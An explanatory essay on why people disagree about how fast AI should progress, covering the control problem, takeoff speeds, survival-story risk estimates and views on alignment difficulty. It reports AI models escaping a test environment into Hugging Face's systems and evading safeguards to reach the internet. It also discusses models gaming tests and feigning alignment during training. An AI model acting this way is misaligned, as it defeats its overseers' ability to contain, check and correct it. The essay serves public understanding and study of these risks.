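# When rapid AI progress is dangerous, when it is safe, and why people disagree about its pace

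## What is the dispute over the pace of AI about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has grown more capable very quickly, and experts disagree about whether it should continue at this pace. Some want companies to build more powerful systems as soon as they can, because they expect those systems to cure diseases, speed up science and raise living standards. Others want companies or governments to hold development back, because they fear that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or that criminals and hostile states will turn such systems into weapons.

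The two sides often want much the same future. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and recalled in the same essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, said he loved "technological acceleration" in the same post where he asked for limits on how far AI should surpass people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). People more often disagree about the technology itself: whether very capable AI will be hard to control, whether researchers will learn to control it soon enough, whether it will act on its own, and whether progress will stop before it becomes dangerous.

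### Basic terms

The control problem is how to ensure that AI systems more capable than people do what people intend, and that people can still overrule them, retrain them or switch them off. A mild early example came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, but it might not have managed to if the models had been far more capable than its engineers.

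Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A coding model that rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes them is misaligned, because its developers wanted a working program. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in an essay on AI acceleration from about 2022, instead define alignment by the broader goals of humanity. Under the first definition, a perfectly aligned system could do great harm if its developer wanted it to.

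Alignment is one way to solve the control problem, but it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Developers might control a misaligned system by monitoring it closely and restricting what it can access. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's leaders argued in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control. Altman's reason was that people may be unable to control what they cannot understand. A loyal adviser, for example, can end up making every decision if nobody else follows the reasoning well enough to object.

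Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. For example, a single AGI system could do the desk work of an accountant, a chemist and a newspaper editor as well as they do, along with most other desk work. A report on AGI by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, sets a similar bar of AI that could readily perform roughly 100% of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. A system that far outdid leading mathematicians, lawyers and generals, each at their own work, would come close.

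Agentic AI pursues goals by acting in the world over many steps. A system that registers an online shop, orders the stock and deals with customers for a month is agentic, while a chatbot that only explains how to open the shop is not. How agentic a system is depends on how many steps it takes before a person looks at what it has done.

A capability plateau is a lasting halt in the growth of AI capabilities. It would be a plateau, for example, if the models of 2035 could do no more than those of 2030 despite having ten times the hardware behind them. A single disappointing year does not count. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* described OpenAI's difficulties in improving its models through larger scale on the same day that OpenAI presented o3, a model that the sceptic François Chollet called a significant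 breakthrough on his own test. The level at which capabilities plateau matters as much for the choice of pace as whether they plateau at all, because a plateau removes the danger only if it comes before AI becomes dangerous.

### Three things that "fast" can mean

People who call AI progress fast may mean that powerful AI will exist soon. In the field's jargon, a person who expects AGI by 2028 has "short timelines."

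They may instead mean a fast takeoff, a quick climb from human-level AI to something far beyond it. People who expect one usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Toner recounts the classic version, in which the mathematician I. J. Good argued about sixty years ago that a machine better than people at every task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

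Or they may mean quick deployment, the speed at which companies and public bodies put AI systems to use. Deployment can lag far behind invention. Someone who expects AGI within three years, but expects hospitals and courts to need another thirty to absorb it, may feel little alarm at a date that frightens others.

The term "takeoff" causes the most confusion. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* catalogues its meanings. The compiler began the catalogue after finding that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something unexpected when pressed for details. Even careful writers measure takeoff from different starting points. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Open Philanthropy puts more weight on an earlier period, when AI is still below human level but already has a huge impact.

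A slower takeoff can also imply shorter timelines. Suppose that building AGI is a task of some fixed difficulty. If AI improves gradually, systems that still fall short of people can already help with research, which brings AGI closer. Researchers would have little such help before a sudden takeoff, so AGI would arrive later.

Each kind of speed creates different risks. Short timelines leave less time for safety research before the first dangerous system exists. Rapid growth in capabilities leaves people less time to notice and correct mistakes while they still can. Quick deployment puts AI into more places where a failure does harm, though it also exposes flaws that laboratory testing might have missed.

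The measures under discussion in late 2026 also act on different speeds. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, so delaying it pushes back the date at which a stronger system exists. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier (the most capable AI of the day) and using that model for research into better ones. This wait is meant to slow the growth of capabilities. Withholding a finished model from the public slows little besides deployment. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, the usual name for slowing frontier development by rule or agreement without stopping it,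 because capabilities keep growing inside the laboratory.

### Four questions

Four questions about the technology do much to decide which pace a person favours.

- Is there a control problem? If systems more capable than people would stay obedient and correctable without special effort, then speed adds no danger of losing control, and the case for waiting has to rest on misuse and social upheaval.
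- Will researchers solve it in time? They have until dangerous capabilities arrive, so slower growth in capabilities gives them longer, provided they can use the extra months.
- Will AI be agentic? A system that only answers questions leaves a person between its output and any action, while a system that acts on its own can do damage before anyone steps in.
- Will capabilities plateau first? If growth halts below the dangerous level, a slowdown gives up benefits to avoid a danger that was never coming.

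Toner divides the technical disagreements in a similar way. She asks how far present methods can go, which is the question of a plateau, and whether future AI will still be a tool, which is close to the question of agency. She also asks how much AI can improve AI. The answer affects two of the four questions, since strong self-improvement would make a low plateau less likely and give researchers less time to solve the control problem.

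The belief that AI will be extremely powerful can support either a slower or a faster pace. Hobbhahn and Räuker argued that greater power raises the stakes and favours delay while alignment is unsolved, but favours haste once it is solved, because moving faster then brings good outcomes sooner. Two people who share this belief and the same values could therefore still want the industry to move at different speeds if they disagree about whether alignment has been solved.

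People who agreed on all four questions could still disagree about whether a delay lowers the risk at all, how much risk is worth accepting to get the benefits sooner, and whether rivals can sustain a slowdown. Some of the disagreement is also about goals. Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority over to superintelligent systems safely and see no need to fight to keep it. Lotz notes that Amodei objected to that reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

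### The two camps and how the dispute developed

An accelerationist, in the broad sense, thinks AI development should continue at its current pace or go faster. Many accelerationists in this sense are not part of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that promotes rapid technological growth. Restraint means deliberately keeping AI capabilities below what companies could build, by slowing, pausing or halting development.

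People in each camp have different reasons for their position. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants speed because he thinks delay causes deaths. Others see little danger, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who in Toner's account expects future systems to stay under control because people will set their objectives and guardrails. Hobbhahn and Räuker describe people for whom acceleration may be a "necessary evil". These people argue that if reckless developers are going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better that careful ones lead and decide who gets access to the strongest systems. So wanting speed is poor evidence that a person thinks AI is safe. Some accelerationists accept a substantial chance of catastrophe, either because they fear a reckless rival more or because they give great weight to the people whom earlier AI could save from disease and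 old age.

The advocates of restraint are at least as divided. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares AI to a bridge that the authorities would close at once if experts disagreed over whether its chance of disaster was small or overwhelming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes both Soares and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but wants a plan in case it is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks only that companies slow down enough to build safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman treat keeping people in charge as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it.

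People also change their positions on pace. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He likens trying to learn from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought the models were well worth studying and the extra time was worth having. His goals had stayed much the same, but he now thought researchers could do more with a delay.

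People were arguing about delaying AI before the dispute became widely known. Around 2022 Hobbhahn and Räuker were asking fellow effective altruists, members of a movement devoted to doing the most good, whether safety research was acceptable if it sped AI up as a side effect. The dispute reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The e/acc movement rose to prominence the same year, and Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November and took him back within days, Prospect, a British magazine, described it as a contest between "doomers" and accelerationists. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it was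 safe and strong public support for it; the AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down, though The Decoder pointed out that they were not yet asking for a slowdown. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) observed that company co-founders and chief scientists were now championing what had been a campaign of sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would also delay, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the passage the same day, in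 which he called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

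## Which combinations of conditions make rapid growth dangerous?

However fast AI progresses, people can lose control of it only if four conditions all hold: there is a control problem, researchers fail to solve it in time, the AI is agentic, and its capabilities pass the dangerous level, at which it could defeat the people trying to stop it.

| Is there a control problem? | Do researchers solve it in time? | Is the AI agentic? | Do capabilities pass the dangerous level? | Can people lose control? |
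|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and faster growth makes it likelier if it leaves researchers less time |
| No | Nothing to solve | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, as long as the solution keeps working |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | No, because a person still decides whether to act on its answers |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | No, because people can still stop it |

Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations, and only the one in the top row of the table is dangerous in this way. Some answers are much more likely than others, so the probability of danger isn't necessarily one in sixteen. Some, such as how agentic a system is, are also matters of degree. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human level. If so, a plateau short of AGI would not guarantee safety.

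A safe answer also removes only the danger of losing control. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone into five types, all of which humanity has to avoid. In three, people intend the killing, acting as states, institutions or individuals. In another the AI intends it, and in the last nobody does. An obedient system that only answers questions could still explain to a terrorist how to make a weapon, so someone who is sure that AI will stay under control may still have reasons to worry about speed.

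### Four ways for humanity to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive AI. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Each premise could be false in two ways, which gives four "survival stories".

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
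- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI with destructive goals exists, but people reliably detect and disable it.

They use "extremely powerful" to mean capable of threatening humanity's survival. Their definition of destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives.

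They see serious obstacles to all four stories. Even human-level AI might endanger humanity if millions of copies ran much of the economy and many weapons, so a technical plateau would have to come early. A ban needs agreement among rivals who each stand to gain by continuing to develop AI. Alignment has to overcome competition between AI and people over scarce resources. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, although it depends on fallible parts, such as the person who has to notice a problem and the switch that shuts the AI down.

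To estimate the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given neither plateau) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. Heads on any toss saves humanity, tails leads to the next toss, and humanity is lost only if all four coins land tails. They work out the result for several imaginary people with different views of the coins. The middle columns below give the chance that each story succeeds if the stories to its left have failed.

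| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The figures are illustrations, not measurements, but they show how quickly disagreements grow. The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, and by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. (The paper attaches that ratio to survival by mistake. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.)

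Cappelen and colleagues also argue that the risk of destruction is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk below 5%, they must believe that alignment or oversight would succeed more than three times in four. The arithmetic is right, but it only shows what an optimist has to believe. Whether that belief is unreasonable depends on the evidence about each story.

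The four stories match the four questions only roughly. Technical plateau is the same as capabilities halting below the dangerous level. The alignment story covers several safe answers. AI might lack destructive goals because no control problem ever arose, because researchers gave it the right goals, or because it is not agentic and pursues no goals of its own. Cappelen and colleagues do not require the AI to care about people, so one that only wanted to study obscure mathematics and left everyone alone would count. Oversight, the other way to solve the control problem, contains AI that remains misaligned.

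Cultural plateau, a permanent ban on the research, has no counterpart among the four questions because people choose whether to impose it. The alignment fan's 21.6% therefore includes a guess, of 20%, about whether humanity will ban the research. A government deciding whether to support a ban cannot treat that guess as fixed, since its own decision would change the likelihood of a ban.

Two other differences matter for pace. Cappelen and colleagues include the danger that a terrorist group uses AI to destroy humanity, so their totals cover more than loss of control. They also look ahead a few thousand years, so they would not count a technical plateau that lasted until 2080 as survival if progress then resumed and ended in disaster. Such a plateau would still matter a great deal to someone choosing a pace today.

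### Why a high risk is not enough to favour slowing down

Suppose someone puts the chance that there is a control problem at 0.8, the chance that researchers fail to solve it in time at 0.5, the chance that AI is agentic at 0.8 and the chance that capabilities pass the dangerous level at 0.7. Each figure assumes that the conditions before it hold. The chance of all four together is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224,

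or about 22%. Now suppose that a delay would give researchers enough time to cut their chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.3. The total becomes 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.134, or about 13%. The delay has lowered the risk by nine percentage points.

A second person agrees with all of this except the last figure. She expects progress to stall early and puts the chance of passing the dangerous level at only 0.1. Her risk is 3.2% without the delay and 1.9% with it. The delay helps researchers as much as before, but it lowers her risk by only 1.3 percentage points because she thinks AI probably won't pass the dangerous level anyway. In general, a delay reduces risk by the change it makes to one factor multiplied by the other three factors.

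A third person puts every factor at 0.95, which makes her total risk 81%. She also thinks the control problem is so hard that the same delay would cut the chance of failure only from 0.95 to 0.94, which lowers her total by less than one percentage point. Her total is more than three times the first person's, yet the delay reduces it by only about a tenth as much. She might well support a permanent ban, which would keep capabilities below the dangerous level, but she has little reason to want an extra year or two.

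So a high risk favours slowing down only if speed changes at least one of the factors. Public debate tends to overlook this condition. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post spread widely, millions of people learned that AI researchers discuss a 10%, 20% or far higher chance of catastrophe. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many ordinary people and lawmakers wanted to know why anyone was racing towards such a technology. That is a fair question, but two researchers who both say 20% may still disagree about pace if only one of them thinks extra time would help.

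Cappelen and colleagues make the same point in a footnote. They suggest that someone choosing a safety strategy may need to know the chance of destruction under that strategy more than the overall chance. For the choice of pace, this means estimating the chance separately for a fast path and a slow path, then comparing the two.

### When delay helps, changes nothing or does harm

Delay lowers the risk when time is the main thing safety researchers lack. If they are two years from a reliable way to detect hidden goals in AI, and dangerous systems are one year away, delaying those systems by a year could let the researchers finish in time, provided they keep working during the delay.

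Some risk stays the same however long people wait. Very capable AI may have a natural tendency to resist correction, and if so, it will have that tendency in 2040 as much as in 2030. Waiting might help researchers discover the tendency but would not remove it. A pause also changes little if safety researchers stop work along with everyone else and all of them resume a year later. Still, Cappelen and colleagues note that if every survival story is going to fail, humanity should want longer timelines. Delay would let everyone live longer before the disaster. If things go well, though, delay means people wait longer for the benefits.

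Delay can also raise the risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out that safe and powerful AI could help prevent other catastrophes. If such an AI would stop a severe pandemic, delaying it would leave people without that protection for longer.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, describes a less obvious way for delay to do harm. Suppose a frightening accident leads governments to ban AI research, and funding for it disappears. Powerful AI arrives anyway, later and mostly through AI improving itself. People now understand it less well than they would have if research had continued, and their methods of control are out of date. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, suggesting that accidents frightened people away from reactor research, so the world still runs older and less safe designs.

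In the example above, suppose that a failed ban raises the chance that the control problem stays unsolved from 0.5 to 0.6. The total risk then rises by about four and a half points, from 22% to about 27%. If a successful ban cuts that chance to 0.3, as the delay did, the total falls by nine points. Attempting the ban then lowers the risk only if it has a better than one in three chance of succeeding. But Grossi's scenario depends on safety research drying up along with everything else. A ban that protected and funded safety work would avoid much of the harm.

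Rapid AI progress might even help bring about a ban. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue that rapid automation could cause enough social unrest to turn voters and politicians against further AI research. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne find the idea interesting but doubt it. They know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field. The Luddites, the best-known case, failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry. Unrest in one country would also do little to restrain another, and AI becomes harder to give up as an economy relies on it more. They do not claim to know which effect is stronger, and nobody has tested it. It would be reckless to speed AI up in the hope that a backlash would stop it.

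### Can the chances simply be multiplied?

The multiplication is valid if each figure is the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. It goes wrong when people estimate each condition separately. Suppose that AI grows quickly in half of all possible futures, and that in those futures it passes the dangerous level and researchers run out of time, while neither happens in the other half. Each condition then has a chance of 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.25, but the true chance of both is 0.5, because they always occur together. Fast growth could plausibly cause both conditions, so separate estimates may well understate the risk.

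Grossi finds a similar overlap between alignment and oversight. The best way to watch over very powerful AI may be to use other AI that is itself trustworthy. If alignment has failed, no such AI exists, and one of the main methods of oversight has failed with it. He begins with someone who has no idea what will happen and gives every story a 50% chance, which makes the risk of destruction 6.25%. He then supposes that half of oversight's chance of success came from methods that need aligned AI. Once those are gone, oversight has only a 25% chance, and the risk becomes

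0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%.

A ban on powerful AI is also a crude method of oversight, and it too has failed by this stage. If Grossi splits oversight's chance of success equally among methods that need aligned AI, methods that rely on a ban and all other methods, only the last third remains, and the risk rises to 10.4%. He describes the first increase, from 6.25% to 9.4%, as roughly 33%, but it is about 50%.

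Grossi accepts that this does not refute the formula. Cappelen and colleagues already ask how likely oversight is to succeed once the other stories have failed, and anyone who answered that carefully would have allowed for the overlap. The size of Grossi's correction also depends on a controversial rule, that people should give equal chances to possibilities they cannot tell apart. If he had divided the methods of oversight differently, he would have got a different number. But he does show how easily someone can write down 50% for each story without thinking about how the stories are connected.

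Better safety methods might lower the risk from today's systems but also make people less willing to slow down before building the next ones. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety technology that stops it. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research. Ten years later, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues add that this is no reason to let accidents happen, since preventing a given accident avoids the harm it would cause and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

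Other critics think the survival stories make the risk look too large. The philosopher Dung points out that humanity might survive in a way not on the list. For example, there could be many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned, which might stop one another from taking over. People would then be safe for much the same reason that no single human has yet managed to destroy humanity. Leaving out any such story makes the risk estimate too high, so Dung treats the estimate as an upper bound. Arguments that describe particular ways for AI to destroy humanity leave out other ways, so they give a lower bound. He recommends using both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

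Cappelen and colleagues accept that their result is an upper bound and are willing to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to working out whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels has probably covered most of the reasons for staying away. This comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people have seen friends miss many parties but nobody has yet seen how humanity fares alongside superhuman AI. Grossi shows how much missing stories could lower the estimate. Adding one unknown story with a 50% chance halves the moderate optimist's risk to about 3.1%, and with four such stories it falls to about 0.4%.

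The 22% in the worked example is a ceiling on the risk from loss of control, because loss of control requires all four conditions but might not follow even if they all hold. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, observes that nation-states have conflicting goals and usually do not destroy one another. He adds that AI might seek only limited power, much as a father wants enough money and power to look after his children but not as much as he could possibly get. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states hold back partly because they can hurt each other, while people may have no way to deter an AI far stronger than they are. This is a good reply, but it does not show that disaster is certain. The 22% also leaves out misuse, so the overall danger from AI could be higher or lower.

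Harm might also build up without any single moment at which AI becomes dangerous. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* distinguishes "decisive" risks, which strike all at once, from "accumulative" ones, which grow slowly. If the risk is accumulative, each year of progress may look harmless, and nobody may find a good moment to stop. Cappelen and colleagues answer that each year also makes AI harder to remove, because more of society comes to depend on it, and that people should count this when they judge whether the year was safe. If harm accumulates, then, the danger of rapid growth depends not only on how prepared people are when AI crosses a threshold, but also on how much of society relies on AI before anyone is sure that something is wrong.

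Correlation matters within a single factor too. The figure of 0.5 for an unsolved control problem covers many safety methods, which may all fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2025) give an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, the same as with one method.

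Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they can fail, including a sudden jump in capabilities and developers' unwillingness to sacrifice performance for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many but not all of these weaknesses. The comparison was theoretical and did not measure how often real systems fail together. They inferred that developers should be more cautious if the failures turn out to be highly correlated. That seems right about the size of the risk, but how much a delay would lower it depends on what researchers do with the time. If ten methods share a weakness and the risk is 0.5, spending a year on an eleventh with the same weakness would barely lower it, but developing a method that works when the others fail could lower it a great deal.

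## Is there a control problem, and how hard is it?

Nobody has yet built AI that is more capable than humans overall, so people argue about the control problem partly from theory and partly from the behaviour of weaker systems. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) summarises the usual argument before looking for flaws in it. The argument is that superhuman AI will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad for people, and that AI with bad goals will probably end up in control of the future. The claim about bad goals is the core of the control problem, and the case for it has three steps.

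### Why AI might not do what people intend

First, people find it hard to say exactly what they want. In Grace's example, an AI told only to maximise a company's revenue might earn the company money for a while and then gather enough influence to do society serious harm. Developers today mostly show a model examples and reward the outputs that people or automatic graders score highly, rather than writing goals down. This moves the difficulty into the scoring, because a model rewarded for answers that look right learns to give them, and some will be wrong.

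The next step in the argument is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. Developers can only train a model in situations they can create, and they cannot safely test whether it would overpower them if it had a real chance. The model might fail innocently, like a driver who learned in a hot country and meets ice for the first time. It might also understand that it is in training and behave well only until its developers release it. Grace accepts that if this can happen, the system's real goals could be almost anything. Developers would then learn little from good test results, because an honest system and a deceptive one would both pass.

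The last step is that people cannot easily check work that exceeds their own. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to make AGI safe. They expect supervision to become harder as the gap between the AI and its supervisor widens, especially when the AI works at machine speed. One example is an AI whose confident answers survive human scrutiny although it knows they are wrong. A patient who cannot judge a surgeon's work can ask another surgeon, but no person could give a second opinion on the work of an AI that surpassed every human expert. Shah and colleagues therefore want to use AI to help supervise AI.

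Investigators have already had to rely on AI to investigate AI. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions. Most were too long to read in the time available, so the researchers gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that it made mistakes they did not catch for some time. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, quotes Wijk as saying that the model was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The difficulty was the amount of material rather than its sophistication,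 and the investigators thought that a person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change.

The three steps are most worrying together. People can tolerate a badly chosen goal if they can notice and correct the result, and bad behaviour in new situations if they can predict it. If they can do neither, they depend on having got the goal right at the start.

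Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the resulting danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the capabilities of AI at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, restrain and interrupt it. The gap between them widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control, so rapid progress does not widen it if control keeps up. Nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, and Sienicki and Sienicki present the formula only as shorthand. They add that the gap may widen and still leave a safe margin, or hold steady at a level that is already unsafe. They also warn that evidence for one step towards disaster does not establish the other steps. For example, proof that developers specify goals badly would not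 show that people will be unable to correct the result.

### How close to human values is close enough?

Grace's main objection is that AI does not need perfect goals. People have different values, and most would not regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. So some range of values must be good enough. The question is whether training produces values within that range, and nobody knows how wide it is.

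Grace thinks training may give an AI values quite close to human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, once argued that human value is fragile. If a programmer left out one part of it, such as people's dislike of boredom, the AI might fill the future with a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face would also look terrible without a nose, yet programs that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People forget items when they write a list from memory, but a system that learns from a great deal of data makes smaller mistakes.

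This is a good answer to the boredom example, but a program that draws faces only has to produce typical ones. A powerful AI would look for the best outcome by its own standards, and that search could lead it to unusual cases where its standards differ from ours. On a smaller scale, an exam similarly measures knowledge fairly well until students start to study the exam instead of the subject.

### How hard people think the problem is

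Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the pessimistic end of the debate. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, but they do not understand what goals those numbers give it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek out energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness. People later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, an AI could perform well in training and still develop goals its developers never intended.

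They also argue that humanity would get only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but researchers can learn only from AI too weak to defeat them. The first system strong enough to win would be the first real test of their methods on such a system, and if the methods failed, nobody would be left to try again.

The comparison with evolution shows that training for one thing can produce a desire for another, but not how often this happens or how bad the result would be. Developers can also inspect AI systems and correct them during training, whereas nothing inspected or corrected organisms as they evolved. The case for near-certain failure therefore depends mainly on whether there is only one attempt and how much researchers can learn before making it.

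Shah and colleagues are more hopeful. In their plan, developers would first try to train a model with the right goals and then, as a second line of defence, monitor it and restrict its access as though it might be an untrustworthy employee. The plan assumes what they call continuity, meaning that AI will not suddenly become far more capable unless developers suddenly put far more computing power or research into it. If they are right, researchers can test their methods on each generation of AI and find the flaws before the next one arrives.

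Their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is narrower than it looks, because the plan covers only AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the new dangers of superintelligence to later work. Continuous progress can also be fast. If AI begins to automate research, several generations could arrive in quick succession, each only a little stronger than the last, and researchers might have too little time to examine any of them.

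Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, thinks that alignment will probably be fairly easy. His first piece of evidence is that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, seemed to understand human morality and act on it. He grants that this could be a pretence but thinks it more likely that alignment carries over to new situations, as it usually does in people. He adds that judging work is generally easier than doing it, so people should be able to supervise AI slightly more capable than themselves. Once they have aligned that AI, it can help them align a slightly stronger one, and so on.

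An early test of Barnett's chain was discouraging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used weak models to train stronger ones through a series of intermediate models. The intermediate steps helped with chess puzzles but not with training a model to judge chatbot answers. The test did not quite match Barnett's proposal, since he assumes that each model in the chain is trustworthy and reasons carefully about what people would want, and the models tested met neither condition. But the chain works only if every model in it does, and a small error could grow as each model passes it to the next.

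Barnett is also less worried about what happens if alignment fails, because he expects misaligned AI to work and trade within existing institutions instead of overthrowing them. Whether he is right about this is a separate question from how hard alignment is.

### What "alignment by default" can mean

Optimists often say that AI will be aligned "by default". They may mean any of four things, and each leads to a different policy.

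| What is supposed to align AI | What it implies for policy |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself, because a sufficiently intelligent system would recognise what is good and do it | No special effort on alignment |
| Ordinary training, because models learn the values that developers reward | Let developers continue, and check that each new model still behaves well |
| Market pressure, because customers avoid AI that misbehaves | Light rules, mainly to make failures public |
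| Market pressure along with ordinary caution, existing law and the usual response of governments | Moderate rules, such as required testing and protection for whistleblowers |

The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be moral is the boldest and has the least support. Intelligent people can be cruel, and nobody has shown that this stops being true at some higher level of intelligence. Even an AI that discovered the true morality might act on it in ways that people would hate. For example, if it concluded that only pleasure matters, it might replace humanity with beings that feel more pleasure.

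Barnett relies mostly on ordinary training. He thinks society usually overregulates new technologies, so he also expects it to respond strongly to AI without a special campaign. A person who relied on training alone would have less reason to want a strong response.

Market pressure works best when customers see the harm and suffer from it. Users will soon abandon a coding assistant that deletes their files. The market gives weaker protection against harm that nobody notices or that falls on strangers. A serious failure can also happen before a model is released, when customers have had no chance to reject it. OpenAI told the investigators that the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research model it had never meant to release.

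People who think alignment needs special effort do not believe in alignment by default in any of these senses, even if they are optimists who expect the effort to succeed. Similarly, an engineer may be confident that a bridge will stand, but only because she expects someone to calculate the loads.

### The evidence of 2026

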